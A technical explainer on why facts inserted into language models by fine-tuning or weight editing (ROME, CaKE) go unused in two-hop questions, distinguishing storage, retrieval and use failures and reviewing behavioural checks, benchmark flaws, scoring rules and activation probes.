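# Storage failure versus retrieval failure: diagnosing why an inserted fact is not used in multi-hop questions

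## What it means for an inserted fact to be stored, retrieved or used

Large language models answer most factual questions from their weights, the parameters that training adjusts. When a fact goes out of date, a developer can insert the new version without retraining the model from scratch, either by fine-tuning, which is brief further training on text that contains the fact, or by weight editing, which is a calculated change to a small part of the weights. An inserted fact has a subject, a relation and an object, for instance *Yulia Lipnitskaya*, *country of citizenship*, *Latvia*. The model usually gives the new object when asked for it directly, but often fails when a question needs the new fact together with a second one. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. After weight editing, the model returned 88% of the new facts, but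 its accuracy on questions that build on such facts fell from 40.5% to 7.4%.

The right repair depends on why the model fails to use the inserted fact. The insertion may have left nothing usable in the weights. The model may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it when answering a multi-hop question, or it may retrieve the fact but not use it in the answer. Researchers have to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers to distinguish these failures, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models studied have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and a few have up to 70 billion, so the findings may not apply to much larger commercial systems.

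### One fact, two wrong answers

For one example in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on the statement that the Russian figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. Shi used a false statement because the model is very unlikely to have seen it in its original training, so any trace of Latvian citizenship in the model should come from the insertion. Shi then had the model complete the sentence "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is".

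This is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Lipnitskaya to her country, and the second from that country to its language. The country is the bridge entity, which the question describes but doesn't name. Given the new fact, the correct completion is "Latvian".

After plain fine-tuning, the model wrote "Latvia", the new object itself, where only a language makes sense. Shi also tried CaKE, a method from *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) that adds specially written reasoning exercises to the training text. After CaKE, the model wrote "Russian", the language of her old country, as if the edit had never happened. The first kind of error is common across Shi's questions of this type, with the bare bridge entity making up between 25% and 56% of the errors after fine-tuning and CaKE.

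### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the design behind all these models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A name like Lipnitskaya takes several. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer updates it by addition:

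hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Each of its many attention heads computes how much to draw from each earlier token and what information to take. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network) works on each token separately. Many researchers treat it as a memory, in which the first step matches patterns in the hidden state and the second adds the information associated with them. The model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token ("is" in Shi's prompt) after the last layer.

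Two constraints follow, and both matter for two-hop questions. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the layers run once, in order, so a result that first appears in layer 20 cannot feed back into layer 5. A model can get around the second constraint by writing down the intermediate result and processing it as new text, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. The questions discussed here require an immediate answer, without that step.

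### How the fact gets in

Fine-tuning adjusts weights step by step until the model gives the desired next word a high probability. Shi trained for 40 passes on one sentence stating the fact and six paraphrases. Each fact got its own LoRA, a compact set of extra weights attached to the attention and MLP matrices of every layer. The objective is to output "Latvia" after words such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of". It doesn't directly constrain any hidden state, and many different internal changes would satisfy it. CaKE keeps this objective but trains on more text. In one of its exercises, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions a certain person's country of citizenship.

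Weight editing computes the change in closed form. The best-known method is ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats the second matrix W of one MLP sublayer as a memory that returns the value Wk for a key k. The key is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over short random lead-in texts. For the value, an optimiser searches for a vector v that would make the model predict "Latvia" if the MLP put it out at that token, while predictions after "Yulia Lipnitskaya is a" stay close to what they were. The new matrix is

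Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by k gives Ŵk = v exactly. For any other key k′, the output shifts by v − Wk times the factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk), which is small unless k′ resembles k in the relevant directions. The edit thus takes effect at one layer, and mainly where the activation looks like the end of Lipnitskaya's name.

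### How a model recalls a single fact

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. Recall went in three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLP sublayers enrich the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name with many attributes of that subject.
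2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract from the subject's hidden state the one attribute that fits the relation, and add it at the last token.

The evidence comes mostly from experiments that disable parts of the model. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which carry the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked at earlier layers, which is why step 2 comes before step 3. In GPT-2, disabling the early MLP sublayers at the subject reduced the share of subject-related words among those readable from its hidden state by about 88%, while disabling attention sublayers reduced it by less than 30%.

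The third step is the least clear-cut. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top-ranked word, and in 31% at least one MLP update did. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some attention heads draw on the relation alone and promote attributes of the right type almost regardless of the subject. The words "official language" may therefore make language names more likely whichever country the prompt names, so a language in the answer slot is weak evidence that the model looked up anything about that country.

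For the prompt "Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of", the account implies that the model gathers information about her (presumably skating and Russia) at the end of her name, and that attention at the last token then picks out "Russia". An insertion can change the answer by altering the information gathered at the name, what attention picks out, or only what the last layers produce after these particular words. ROME is designed to make the first change. Fine-tuning may make any of the three, and the answer to the direct question doesn't show which one occurred.

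Where a fact sits in the network is less settled. Meng and colleagues located factual associations in the MLP sublayers of the middle layers. Geva and colleagues also found them in the early MLP sublayers, and partly in the parameters of attention heads. They cite a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues that an edit can succeed in layers other than those where such methods locate the fact. It therefore seems safer to define storage by whether a question can elicit the fact than by where the fact is located.

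### From one hop to two

To answer a two-hop question, the model has to do something like this twice in a single pass. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the usual pathway in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The early layers resolve the bridge entity, John Lennon, at the last token of the phrase that describes him. Middle layers pass this information to the last token of the prompt, where later layers resolve the second hop. Yao and colleagues found the same order in Qwen2.5-7B. When the model answered correctly and they could detect the entities, the bridge first appeared around layer 4 of 28 on average, and the answer around layer 16.

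In Shi's prompt, the describing phrase is "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship", so the bridge position is the end of the word "citizenship". If the usual pathway holds, the model forms a representation of a country there, passes it to the position of "is", and uses it there to produce a language.

The early layers can add information about a subject named in the prompt, which gives the first hop an advantage over the second. The word "Latvia" never occurs in the prompt, so if the country first emerges in layer 10, the model cannot use what layers 1 to 9 store about it. Biran and colleagues propose this as a reason why models fail two-hop questions even when they can answer each half, and it also applies to unedited models.

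It also suggests how an inserted fact can take effect too late in the model's layers. Yao and colleagues make this argument about WISE, an editing method that changes a late layer. In one edit they traced, the new answer rose sharply in rank only at layer 29. That is early enough for a direct question, but if the inserted fact is the first hop, the model may already have completed that hop with the old country.

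Biran and colleagues expect that other pathways exist. For example, a model could associate Lipnitskaya directly with the Russian language, without going through a country. The researchers filtered out questions that their models could answer by such shortcuts.

### Three failures, and a fourth case

*Storage failure* means that the insertion did not leave the fact in the weights in a form that any suitable question can retrieve. For example, the edited model still answers "Russia" however the user asks which country Lipnitskaya is a citizen of. One failed prompt is not enough to establish storage failure. A borderline case is a model that completes the training sentence word for word but fails on every reworded question. It has learned a string, so storage failure seems the better label. Storage failure is rare with Shi's fine-tuning recipe. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered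 direct questions with the new fact 97% to 100% of the time.

*Retrieval failure* means that the model outputs the inserted fact when asked directly, but the new entity does not appear in its activations on the two-hop question. For example, the model answers the direct question with "Latvia", but while it processes the longer prompt, its hidden states represent Russia or no particular country at the bridge position, and Latvia does not appear anywhere. The second hop may then work correctly on the wrong input and produce "Russian". This diagnosis depends on not finding Latvia, so it can be no more reliable than the method used to look for it.

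*Use failure* means that the new entity appears in those activations but the later computation does not act on it. Latvia is readable in the hidden states, but the answer is still wrong, possibly because Latvia emerged too late for the layers that could supply a language. Yao and colleagues describe two other possible causes, which they call propagation failure (the bridge entity never reaches the last token) and weak signal (it reaches the last token but is too faint to trigger the second hop).

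In the fourth case, the second hop fails by itself. If the model cannot name the official language of Latvia when the question names the country, fixing how it stores or retrieves Lipnitskaya's citizenship will not help. Shi found that the unedited models could answer 86% to 91% of the second hops alone, so roughly one chain in ten would fail for this reason. Insertion can also damage facts the model could previously recall. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 83% of the unrelated questions it had got right before, so the second hop should be tested on the edited model.

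| Case | "Which country is Lipnitskaya a citizen of?" | Country in the activations on the two-hop question | "What is the official language of Latvia?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage failure | Russia | Russia | Latvian |
| Retrieval failure | Latvia | Russia, or none | Latvian |
| Use failure | Latvia | Latvia | Latvian |
| Second hop fails by itself | Latvia | Latvia | Wrong answer |

A real model can have two of these failures at once. A wrong answer also may not be due to the edit, since Shi's unedited models answered correctly only 51% to 55% of the time on the same chains with their original facts.

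The answer "Russian" looks like a retrieval failure, but "Latvia" is not reliable evidence of a use failure, even though the new country appears in the answer. Shi's prompt ends in "where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is", which is very nearly the direct question, and fine-tuning has trained the model to follow such words with "Latvia". It could do so at the last token while the bridge position still represents Russia. Something similar happened in another of Shi's test questions, where the edit replaced John le Carré with Norman Lear. Two of the edited models answered "Norman Lear", although in both the hidden state at the bridge position was closer to le Carré.

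The answer "Russian" is ambiguous too. The second hop may have used the old country, as Shi infers, but the model could also give this answer because it directly associates Lipnitskaya with Russian, or because Latvia appeared only after the second hop had run.

### Other meanings of "stored" and "retrieved"

Authors define these words differently, so readers can easily mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in findings. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines its terms by a model's behaviour. A model "encodes" a fact if it usually reproduces it in at least one of two tasks that supply the original surrounding text. It "knows" the fact only if it usually answers all four test questions, two of which run in reverse, from object to subject. If a model encodes a fact but does not know it, even when allowed to reason first, that is a "recall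 failure". On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98%, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33%. These definitions and results concern single facts, so a recall failure can occur without a two-hop question. For example, a model that reliably answers "Latvia" but cannot work backwards from Latvia to the skater would count as a recall failure.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also uses a behavioural test of recall, which supplies the first token of the answer and checks whether the model can produce the rest. It cites earlier studies in which classifiers read the correct answer from hidden states while the model's output was wrong. If a classifier could read the bridge entity from the hidden states when a model answered a two-hop question incorrectly, that would point to a use failure.

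Papers use "routing" to describe different failures. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses it for cases where a user's question brings up a different fact from the intended one, which is close to a retrieval failure. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues use it for a failure that happens after storage has succeeded, when information exists at some layers but does not reach the layers that do the reasoning. This is closer to a use failure, though the match is imperfect. Their evidence is that moving a hidden state from the subject's name to another layer can produce the right answer, but that state need not have represented the new bridge entity at its original layer.

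Shi calls the same behaviour a "write-time failure". On this view, fine-tuning stores the fact as a word to output, but the second hop needs an entity it can work from. The symptom is a retrieval failure as defined above, but the cause is how the insertion stored the fact. Shi's explanation therefore sounds like a storage failure, while Dai and colleagues' description of the gap as "a routing problem, not a capacity one" sounds like a retrieval failure.

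Asking whether storage or retrieval failed combines three separate questions: whether any suitable prompt can elicit the inserted fact, whether this two-hop question retrieves it, and whether the model's later layers then use it. Direct questions about the fact can settle the first. Failures of retrieval and of use can produce the same wrong answer, so distinguishing them requires evidence from the model's activations.

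## Checks to run before looking inside the model

Four checks need only the model's answers, so they also work on commercial models, and it makes sense to run them before recording any hidden states. The first two test whether the edited model can state the new fact and whether it can answer the second hop when the question names the entity. The third tests whether the unedited model could answer the same two-hop question from its original facts, and the fourth tests whether the edited model reaches the right answer when allowed to reason step by step. These checks can rule out the other explanations for a wrong answer, but they cannot separate a retrieval failure from a use failure.

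### Stating the new fact

The first check is to ask the model which country Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of, using wordings that were not in the training text. Answering "Latvia" to these questions rules out storage failure, but completing the training sentence does not.

Many published recall figures are too high to rely on for this purpose. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) applied six editing methods to Llama-2-7b-chat and scored the edits in two ways. The usual way feeds the model the correct answer token by token (teacher forcing) and checks only whether it would have predicted each next token, so one wrong token does not affect the rest. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. The edits succeeded 96.8% of the time by this measure, but 38.5% of the time when the model had to write its own answer and stop by itself. ROME's success rate fell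 from 95.5% to 58.5% on the original wording, and from 74.4% to 41.1% on rewordings.

A low score under the realistic procedure does not always mean storage failure. GRACE and WISE, the two methods whose scores fell furthest, lost ground mainly because the edited models gave the correct answer and then added something false. The outputs are therefore worth reading before concluding that a fact is missing. Shi's models also wrote their own answers, so teacher forcing did not inflate their recall.

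### Knowing the second hop

The second check is to ask the edited model for the official language of Latvia. A correct answer rules out a failure of the second hop by itself.

A single multi-hop score does not show where the failure occurred. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports GPT-J's accuracy separately on the edited hop in a new wording, the unedited hop, and the two-hop question. It also separates the 240 cases with an edited first hop from the 359 with an edited second hop.

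Single-hop failures can account for a large share of the errors. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods. Between 25% and 44% of their cases failed at the single-hop stage, depending on the model and method. Their chains ran to four hops and sometimes needed several edits, so a test with one edit and two hops would probably have fewer such failures. Cases that fail at this stage are not evidence about whether a model can reason from a new fact.

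In Shi's results, single-hop accuracy was 97% to 100% for the new fact and 86% to 91% for the second hop. If errors on the two hops are independent, even a model that always combined the facts it knew would answer only 83% (0.97 × 0.86) to 91% (1.00 × 0.91) of the two-hop questions correctly.

### When the new object is itself the answer

Two-hop questions about an inserted fact come in two types, and a score that mixes them is of little use for diagnosis. In the question about the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, the bridge is the new object, Latvia. Suppose instead that a developer inserts the statement that Stephen King is a citizen of Latvia and asks for the country of citizenship of the author of *Misery*. Here the bridge is King, whom the model had learned about before the insertion. The answer is "Latvia", which fine-tuning trained the model to output, so the model may get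 this question right without being able to use the new fact in any other way.

MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, tests edited models on chains of two to four facts. The chains come from Wikidata and use 37 common relations. One part of the benchmark uses counterfactual edits, and the other uses real changes over time. A language model wrote three differently worded questions for each chain, and a case counts as correct if the edited model answers any of them correctly. Each case also lists the single-hop questions for the facts in its chain, so a researcher can run the first three checks on the same chain.

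In the test set that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, the new object is the final answer in 241 of the 300 two-hop questions. Plain fine-tuning gets 0.81 to 0.89 of such questions right. Shi also collected 213 questions in which the new object is the bridge, and fine-tuning scores about 0.30 on these for all three models. On the full Qwen2.5 set it scores 0.71, which is what 241 questions at 0.81 and 59 at 0.30 would give. Mixing the two types of question can reverse a comparison between methods. CaKE scores higher than plain fine-tuning on the mixed set (0.75 against 0.71) but lower on the bridge questions (0.27 against about 0.30).

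RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, separates the types. In its first set of compositional tests, the new object always leads to something the model already knew. In its second set, the new object is the answer, and the question reaches it through another subject. Shi ran both sets on 273 edits to well-known entities. Fine-tuning scored 0.26 to 0.30 on the first set and 0.76 to 0.80 on the second, although the second had only 25 to 40 questions per model. RippleEdits also attaches condition queries to each test. Shi dropped every test where the unedited model got these queries wrong, which amounts to running the second check in advance.

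MQuAKE needs more care. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit by a different team from the benchmark's creators, examined the commonly used subset of 3,000 cases. In 672 of them, all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One case should ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but every wording asks for Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer should not change that answer, so a model that correctly keeps its answer is marked as failing to reason. The audit also found that 998 cases conflict with other edits when a researcher applies all 3,000 at once. These conflicts don't arise when edits are applied one at a time, as in Shi's experiments. Shi's published examples also state both relations, unlike the Mohler questions.

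### The model's score with its own facts

The edited model's accuracy of 0.30, when it knows both the new fact and the second hop, is a fall from about 0.5 rather than from near-perfection. Models are poor at joining facts in a single pass, wherever the facts came from. Shi tested the unedited models on the same 213 chains with the original facts in place, so that Lipnitskaya leads to Russia and Russia to Russian. Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% correctly, Llama-3-8B 51% and Qwen3-8B 52%.

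This own-knowledge baseline separates the insertion failure from a weakness the models already had. Perfect joining would give scores of 83% to 91%, but the models score only a little over 50% on their own knowledge. Only the further drop, from about 50% to 30%, came with the insertion, so a diagnosis has to explain that drop and not the whole drop from 100%. An edited model that scored at its baseline would have no insertion problem left, even if it still got many questions wrong.

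The drop is too large to be noise, since the 95% intervals on Qwen2.5-7B don't overlap: 0.48 to 0.61 for the baseline and 0.24 to 0.36 after fine-tuning. It also persists in larger models, at least up to 14 billion parameters, where Shi's figures are 0.61 for the baseline and 0.38 after fine-tuning.

The averages don't show that the model composes partly different chains after fine-tuning. Of the chains that Qwen2.5-7B composed with its original facts, it composed only 37% after fine-tuning. These make up 20% of all the questions (0.54 × 0.37), so the other ten points of the 0.30 come from chains it had previously got wrong. One reason is that an edit also changes the second hop. The model now has to find the language of Latvia instead of Russia, and may know that fact better or worse. The baseline is therefore much more informative about a set of questions than about a single one.

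### Answering in steps

The last check lets the model write out the intermediate facts, as in "Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, and the official language of Latvia is Latvian." This splits the two-hop question into two direct ones. Success rules out storage failure and a missing second hop, and shows that the model understood the question. If the same model fails when it must answer immediately, the fault lies in joining the facts within one pass, leaving retrieval failure and use failure as the possible causes.

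The clearest demonstration is in Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. They made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the single facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training text also contained the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The other 243 chains were used for testing. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could reason in steps, but scored at chance when they could not. In the two models where answer probabilities could be measured, the correct answer was no more probable than an answer shuffled in from another question.

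Failure on this check is harder to interpret. When Balesni and colleagues removed the worked step-by-step examples from the training text, Llama 3 8B still recalled the single facts but became much worse at reasoning with them step by step. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened its ability to reason aloud about these facts, although they were still stored. Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME or a related method, MEMIT, and found that prompting it to reason in steps raised accuracy to only between 12% and 20%. GPT-J is a small model from 2021, and some of these questions have four hops, so weak reasoning may explain some of the failures.

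The written steps are often more informative than the score. If the first step gives "Russia", the model did not produce the new fact under this wording, and the researcher should go back to the first check. *PokeMQA* (2023) counts an answer only if every intermediate answer matches the correct chain, which excludes correct guesses that follow faulty reasoning. This rule requires a prompt that makes the model break the question down in a fixed format.

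Balesni and colleagues also built a semi-synthetic version of their benchmark that is closer to the case of Lipnitskaya. Each fictional person is linked to a real entity ("Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala"), and the two-hop question asks for a fact about that entity that the model has already learned, such as who created Scala. Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the new facts, but the test reused questions from training, so it does not show whether the model can recall them in new wordings. The model correctly answered about 65% of the second-hop questions on their own, and about 20% of the two-hop questions when it did not write out intermediate steps. Because the people are fictional, it could not have relied on a remembered association between the person and the answer.

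This benchmark lacks a baseline. The model has no earlier knowledge of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, so we cannot tell how much of the fall from 65% to 20% would also occur with familiar facts. The minimum check is to measure how often the model guesses correctly. Shi ran a version with 1,380 questions and found that the models answered 8% to 9% correctly before learning anything about the people. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B reached 17% and Qwen2.5-7B reached 11%, so the new facts raised Qwen's accuracy by about two percentage points.

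A variant of the check puts the facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, with no fine-tuning, one relevant chain of facts among ten irrelevant ones, and it could answer some two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. This shows that the model can combine two facts in one pass when both are in the prompt. They got a similar result by always placing the two facts in the same training document, but that is weaker evidence because such training could link the question's subject directly to the answer.

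### Stored facts that a direct question misses

Step-by-step reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact, so a failed direct question does not prove storage failure. The evidence comes from behavioural tests that Calderon and colleagues published in February 2026, in which they graded about 4 million responses from 13 models.

One test of whether a model has encoded a fact recreates the context in which the model probably saw it during training. The test uses a Wikipedia passage, typically around 100 words long, cut off just before the object of the fact. The model is asked to complete the last sentence and, separately, to answer a direct question that replaces it. It gets eight attempts at each task, and more than half of its gradable answers to either one must be correct. Reasoning is off at this stage, because the model might otherwise work out a fact it had not stored. A second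 test, of knowledge, asks about the fact without the passage. A model may complete a text about Oasis's first gig, at the Boardwalk club, and still be unable to say which famous band played its first gig there.

Larger models improved mostly by encoding more facts. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common. Rarity affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

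Reasoning before the answer ("thinking") recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with only 5% to 20% of those it had not encoded, at least in models trained to reason this way. This suggests that the encoding test detects a real difference between the two groups of facts, and that thinking helps models find stored facts. Models could instead be inferring the answers from other facts. That seems less likely for single-hop facts, but Calderon and colleagues concede that a model that never encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

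For an inserted fact, the training text takes the place of the Wikipedia passage. If the edited model doesn't answer "Latvia" to a direct question, the researcher can supply a context like the training text, and separately let the model think, before diagnosing storage failure. If the model answers a reworded question after thinking, it has stored the fact. If it can only finish its training passage, it has encoded the fact by Calderon and colleagues' definition, but that is of little help with a two-hop question. Their percentages should not carry over to editing, because a model may have been trained on many texts containing a Wikipedia fact but only seven sentences containing an inserted one.

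### Answers that bypass the bridge

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without going through the bridge. Ju and colleagues give the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games. If the training data often linked those Games with Asia, a model could answer "Asia" without working out the host country. An edit that changes the host country to France would then leave the answer unchanged. In more than two thirds of the 3,000 MQuAKE chains that Ju and colleagues examined, the first subject and the final answer occur together somewhere in Wikipedia.

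One study counted a failure as a shortcut if the edited model answered every single-hop question correctly but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. This happened with at least one of three wordings in 15% to 24% of cases. These results don't establish that the model took a shortcut, because a retrieval failure can also produce the old answer.

Ju and colleagues have some evidence that old answers come from direct associations between subject and answer. The old answer persisted most where the two occur together most often. In cases with more than ten joint occurrences, they also switched off the MLP neurons that contributed most to the multi-hop answers. In LLaMA-2 edited with ROME, old-answer failures fell from 32.1% to 25.4% of those cases, but successes rose only from 17.7% to 19.2%. So direct associations probably cause some of the old answers, but weakening them seldom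 makes the model use the new fact.

Biran and colleagues screen for shortcuts by deleting part of the question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also try "The spouse of the performer is", to catch answers that are merely popular, and "The spouse of Imagine is", to catch a direct link between the song and Yoko Ono. If the model completes either prompt with "Yoko Ono", they discard the question. The filter removed 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. For the skater, the second prompt would be "The official language of Yulia Lipnitskaya is". A model that completes this with "Russian" may have used the same association in the full question.

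Shortcuts make the drop from the own-knowledge baseline look larger. The link from Lipnitskaya to Russian, for example, gives the right answer before the edit and the wrong one after it, so a question that the model never answered in two hops looks like one that the insertion caused it to get wrong. In Shi's rough measure of the problem, on a related set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer in 7.9% of cases when the question named a different subject with a different bridge. If the same rate held for the 213 bridge questions, shortcuts could explain up to 8 of the 24 points that Qwen2.5 loses, which would leave most of the drop unexplained.

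### Strict and lenient scoring

Shi's default scoring rule, which follows Yao and colleagues, is lenient. The model receives each question both as a sentence to complete and as a direct question, and generates ten tokens for each. A case counts as correct if the answer or an alias appears anywhere in either output. The strict rule requires the answer in the first clause and rejects any output that also names the bridge or the old answer.

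It makes sense to reject outputs that name the bridge, because a model that writes "Latvia, where people speak Latvian" has done the first hop in words and no longer has to join the facts internally. Balesni and colleagues also reject such answers. The check has to match whole words, since a plain text search would find "Latvia" inside the correct answer, "Latvian".

Strict scoring lowers the fine-tuning score on Qwen2.5 from 0.30 to 0.15, but it also lowers the baseline from 0.54 to 0.35, so the fine-tuning drop does not by itself show a much worse failure. A third way of counting keeps the lenient rule but drops 31 questions whose answer occurs in the training text. For example, a paraphrase that asks "which Asian country" gives away the answer to a later question about the continent.

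| Model | Lenient: own facts / fine-tuned | Strict: own facts / fine-tuned | Lenient, without the 31 questions: own facts / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.22 |

Inserting the fact lowers the score by 21 to 24 points under the lenient rule and by 16 to 20 under the strict one. Without the 31 questions, the drop is 28 to 32 points. The Qwen2.5 figures suggest that the fine-tuned model answered about 26 of those 31 correctly, so including them hides part of the failure. The score falls under every way of counting, but the size of the drop depends on the rule, so comparing a strict score with a lenient baseline would be a serious mistake.

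Other scoring choices matter about as much. MQuAKE words each question in three ways and counts it as correct if the model gets any one of them right. In Ju and colleagues' data, LLaMA-2 edited with ROME scores 12.2% under this rule, but it answered all three wordings correctly in only 3.8% of cases. A short output limit also lowers the scores of models that give longer answers. Shi tested a training method that teaches the model to put a description before each name, and its score on Qwen2.5 rose from 0.25 to 0.36 when the limit let the model finish its sentence.

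Accuracy can also miss partial success. In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues placed facts about ten other chains between the two relevant facts in each training document. Llama 3 8B scored at chance on the two-hop questions, yet it gave the correct answers a higher probability than shuffled ones. A model's output probabilities, where available, are worth checking before treating a score of zero as a complete failure to join the facts.

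## Reading the bridge entity from the activations

When an edited model passes the checks on its answers but still gets the two-hop question wrong, a researcher has to find out whether Latvia appears in the hidden states while the model processes that question. A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers, so the researcher needs a method for translating it into entities. Several methods exist, and they sometimes give different results.

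### Where to look and what to compare

The first place to read is the bridge position, the word "citizenship" in "the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". Many studies read at the end of the subject's name instead. The two positions are the same token in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", but in the Lipnitskaya example the name ends two words before the bridge position. At "Lipnitskaya" the model has not yet processed "holds citizenship", and the phrase could still end in "was born" or "trains". A reading there shows what the model associates with her, but not what it retrieved for this question.

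The last token ("is") is a worse place to look, since Latvia there may be nothing more than the wrong answer taking shape.

Reading every layer makes sense, but an entity that first appears at the bridge position in a very late layer can no longer affect the answer. Shi located this limit in unedited models, using questions they answered correctly, by blocking all later tokens from attending to the bridge position from a chosen layer onward. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking from layer 22 kept 86% of the correct answers, and blocking from layer 24 kept 99%. By the same test, the limit is layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and layer 26 in Qwen3-8B.

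Blocking from the early layers removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers. In the remaining cases, the models answered correctly without the bridge position, either through a shortcut or because other tokens carried the information. The model may therefore have retrieved Latvia even if the reading at "citizenship" is empty, so the other tokens from the name onward are worth reading too.

The reading should compare at least three entities: the new object (Latvia), the old one (Russia), and an unrelated one of the same type, such as Portugal. Without Portugal, a state that represents only "some European country" could pass for Latvia. Two more runs serve as controls:

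- The unedited model on the same question. If the method can't find Russia there, its failure to find Latvia after the edit means little.
- The edited model on the same question about a different person. If Latvia appears there too, the edit has made it more likely everywhere.

The second risk occurred in Shi's three models. After plain fine-tuning, they kept only 26% to 42% of their correct answers about the same relation for other subjects.

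### Trained probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from hidden states. Here the property is a country, and the usual choice is a linear classifier with a weight vector w and an offset b for each country:

P(country c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The researcher trains one probe per layer to predict a person's country of citizenship from the hidden state at the bridge position. The training set covers many people whose citizenship the unedited model gives correctly, and the researcher holds out some people to check that the probes work on new names. The researcher then applies each probe to the edited model's hidden state at "citizenship".

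A probe can find information in any direction of the hidden state, including directions that have little to do with the words the model outputs. But it may learn to predict a country from the spelling of a name, and would then return Russia for Yulia Lipnitskaya regardless of the edit. A probe also needs new labelled data for every relation, and fine-tuning may shift the hidden states so much that a probe trained on the unedited model no longer works on the edited one.

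*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough probing of inserted facts. It trains truth probes, which have two classes, true and false, on the edited model's own states. It compares three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept a false fact: a persuasive system prompt, a weight-editing method called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the fact as true. That is far more text than the seven sentences Shi used for each fact.

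They trained the probe at layer 35 on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the inserted fact and one with the original. A pair counted as a success only if the probe classified the inserted statement as true and the original as false. Prompting and the generated documents both did well, except on facts that contradict basic science or history, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. However, the prompted models often stopped asserting the false fact when another model argued against it, so this probe can classify a statement as true even if the model will stop asserting it when challenged.

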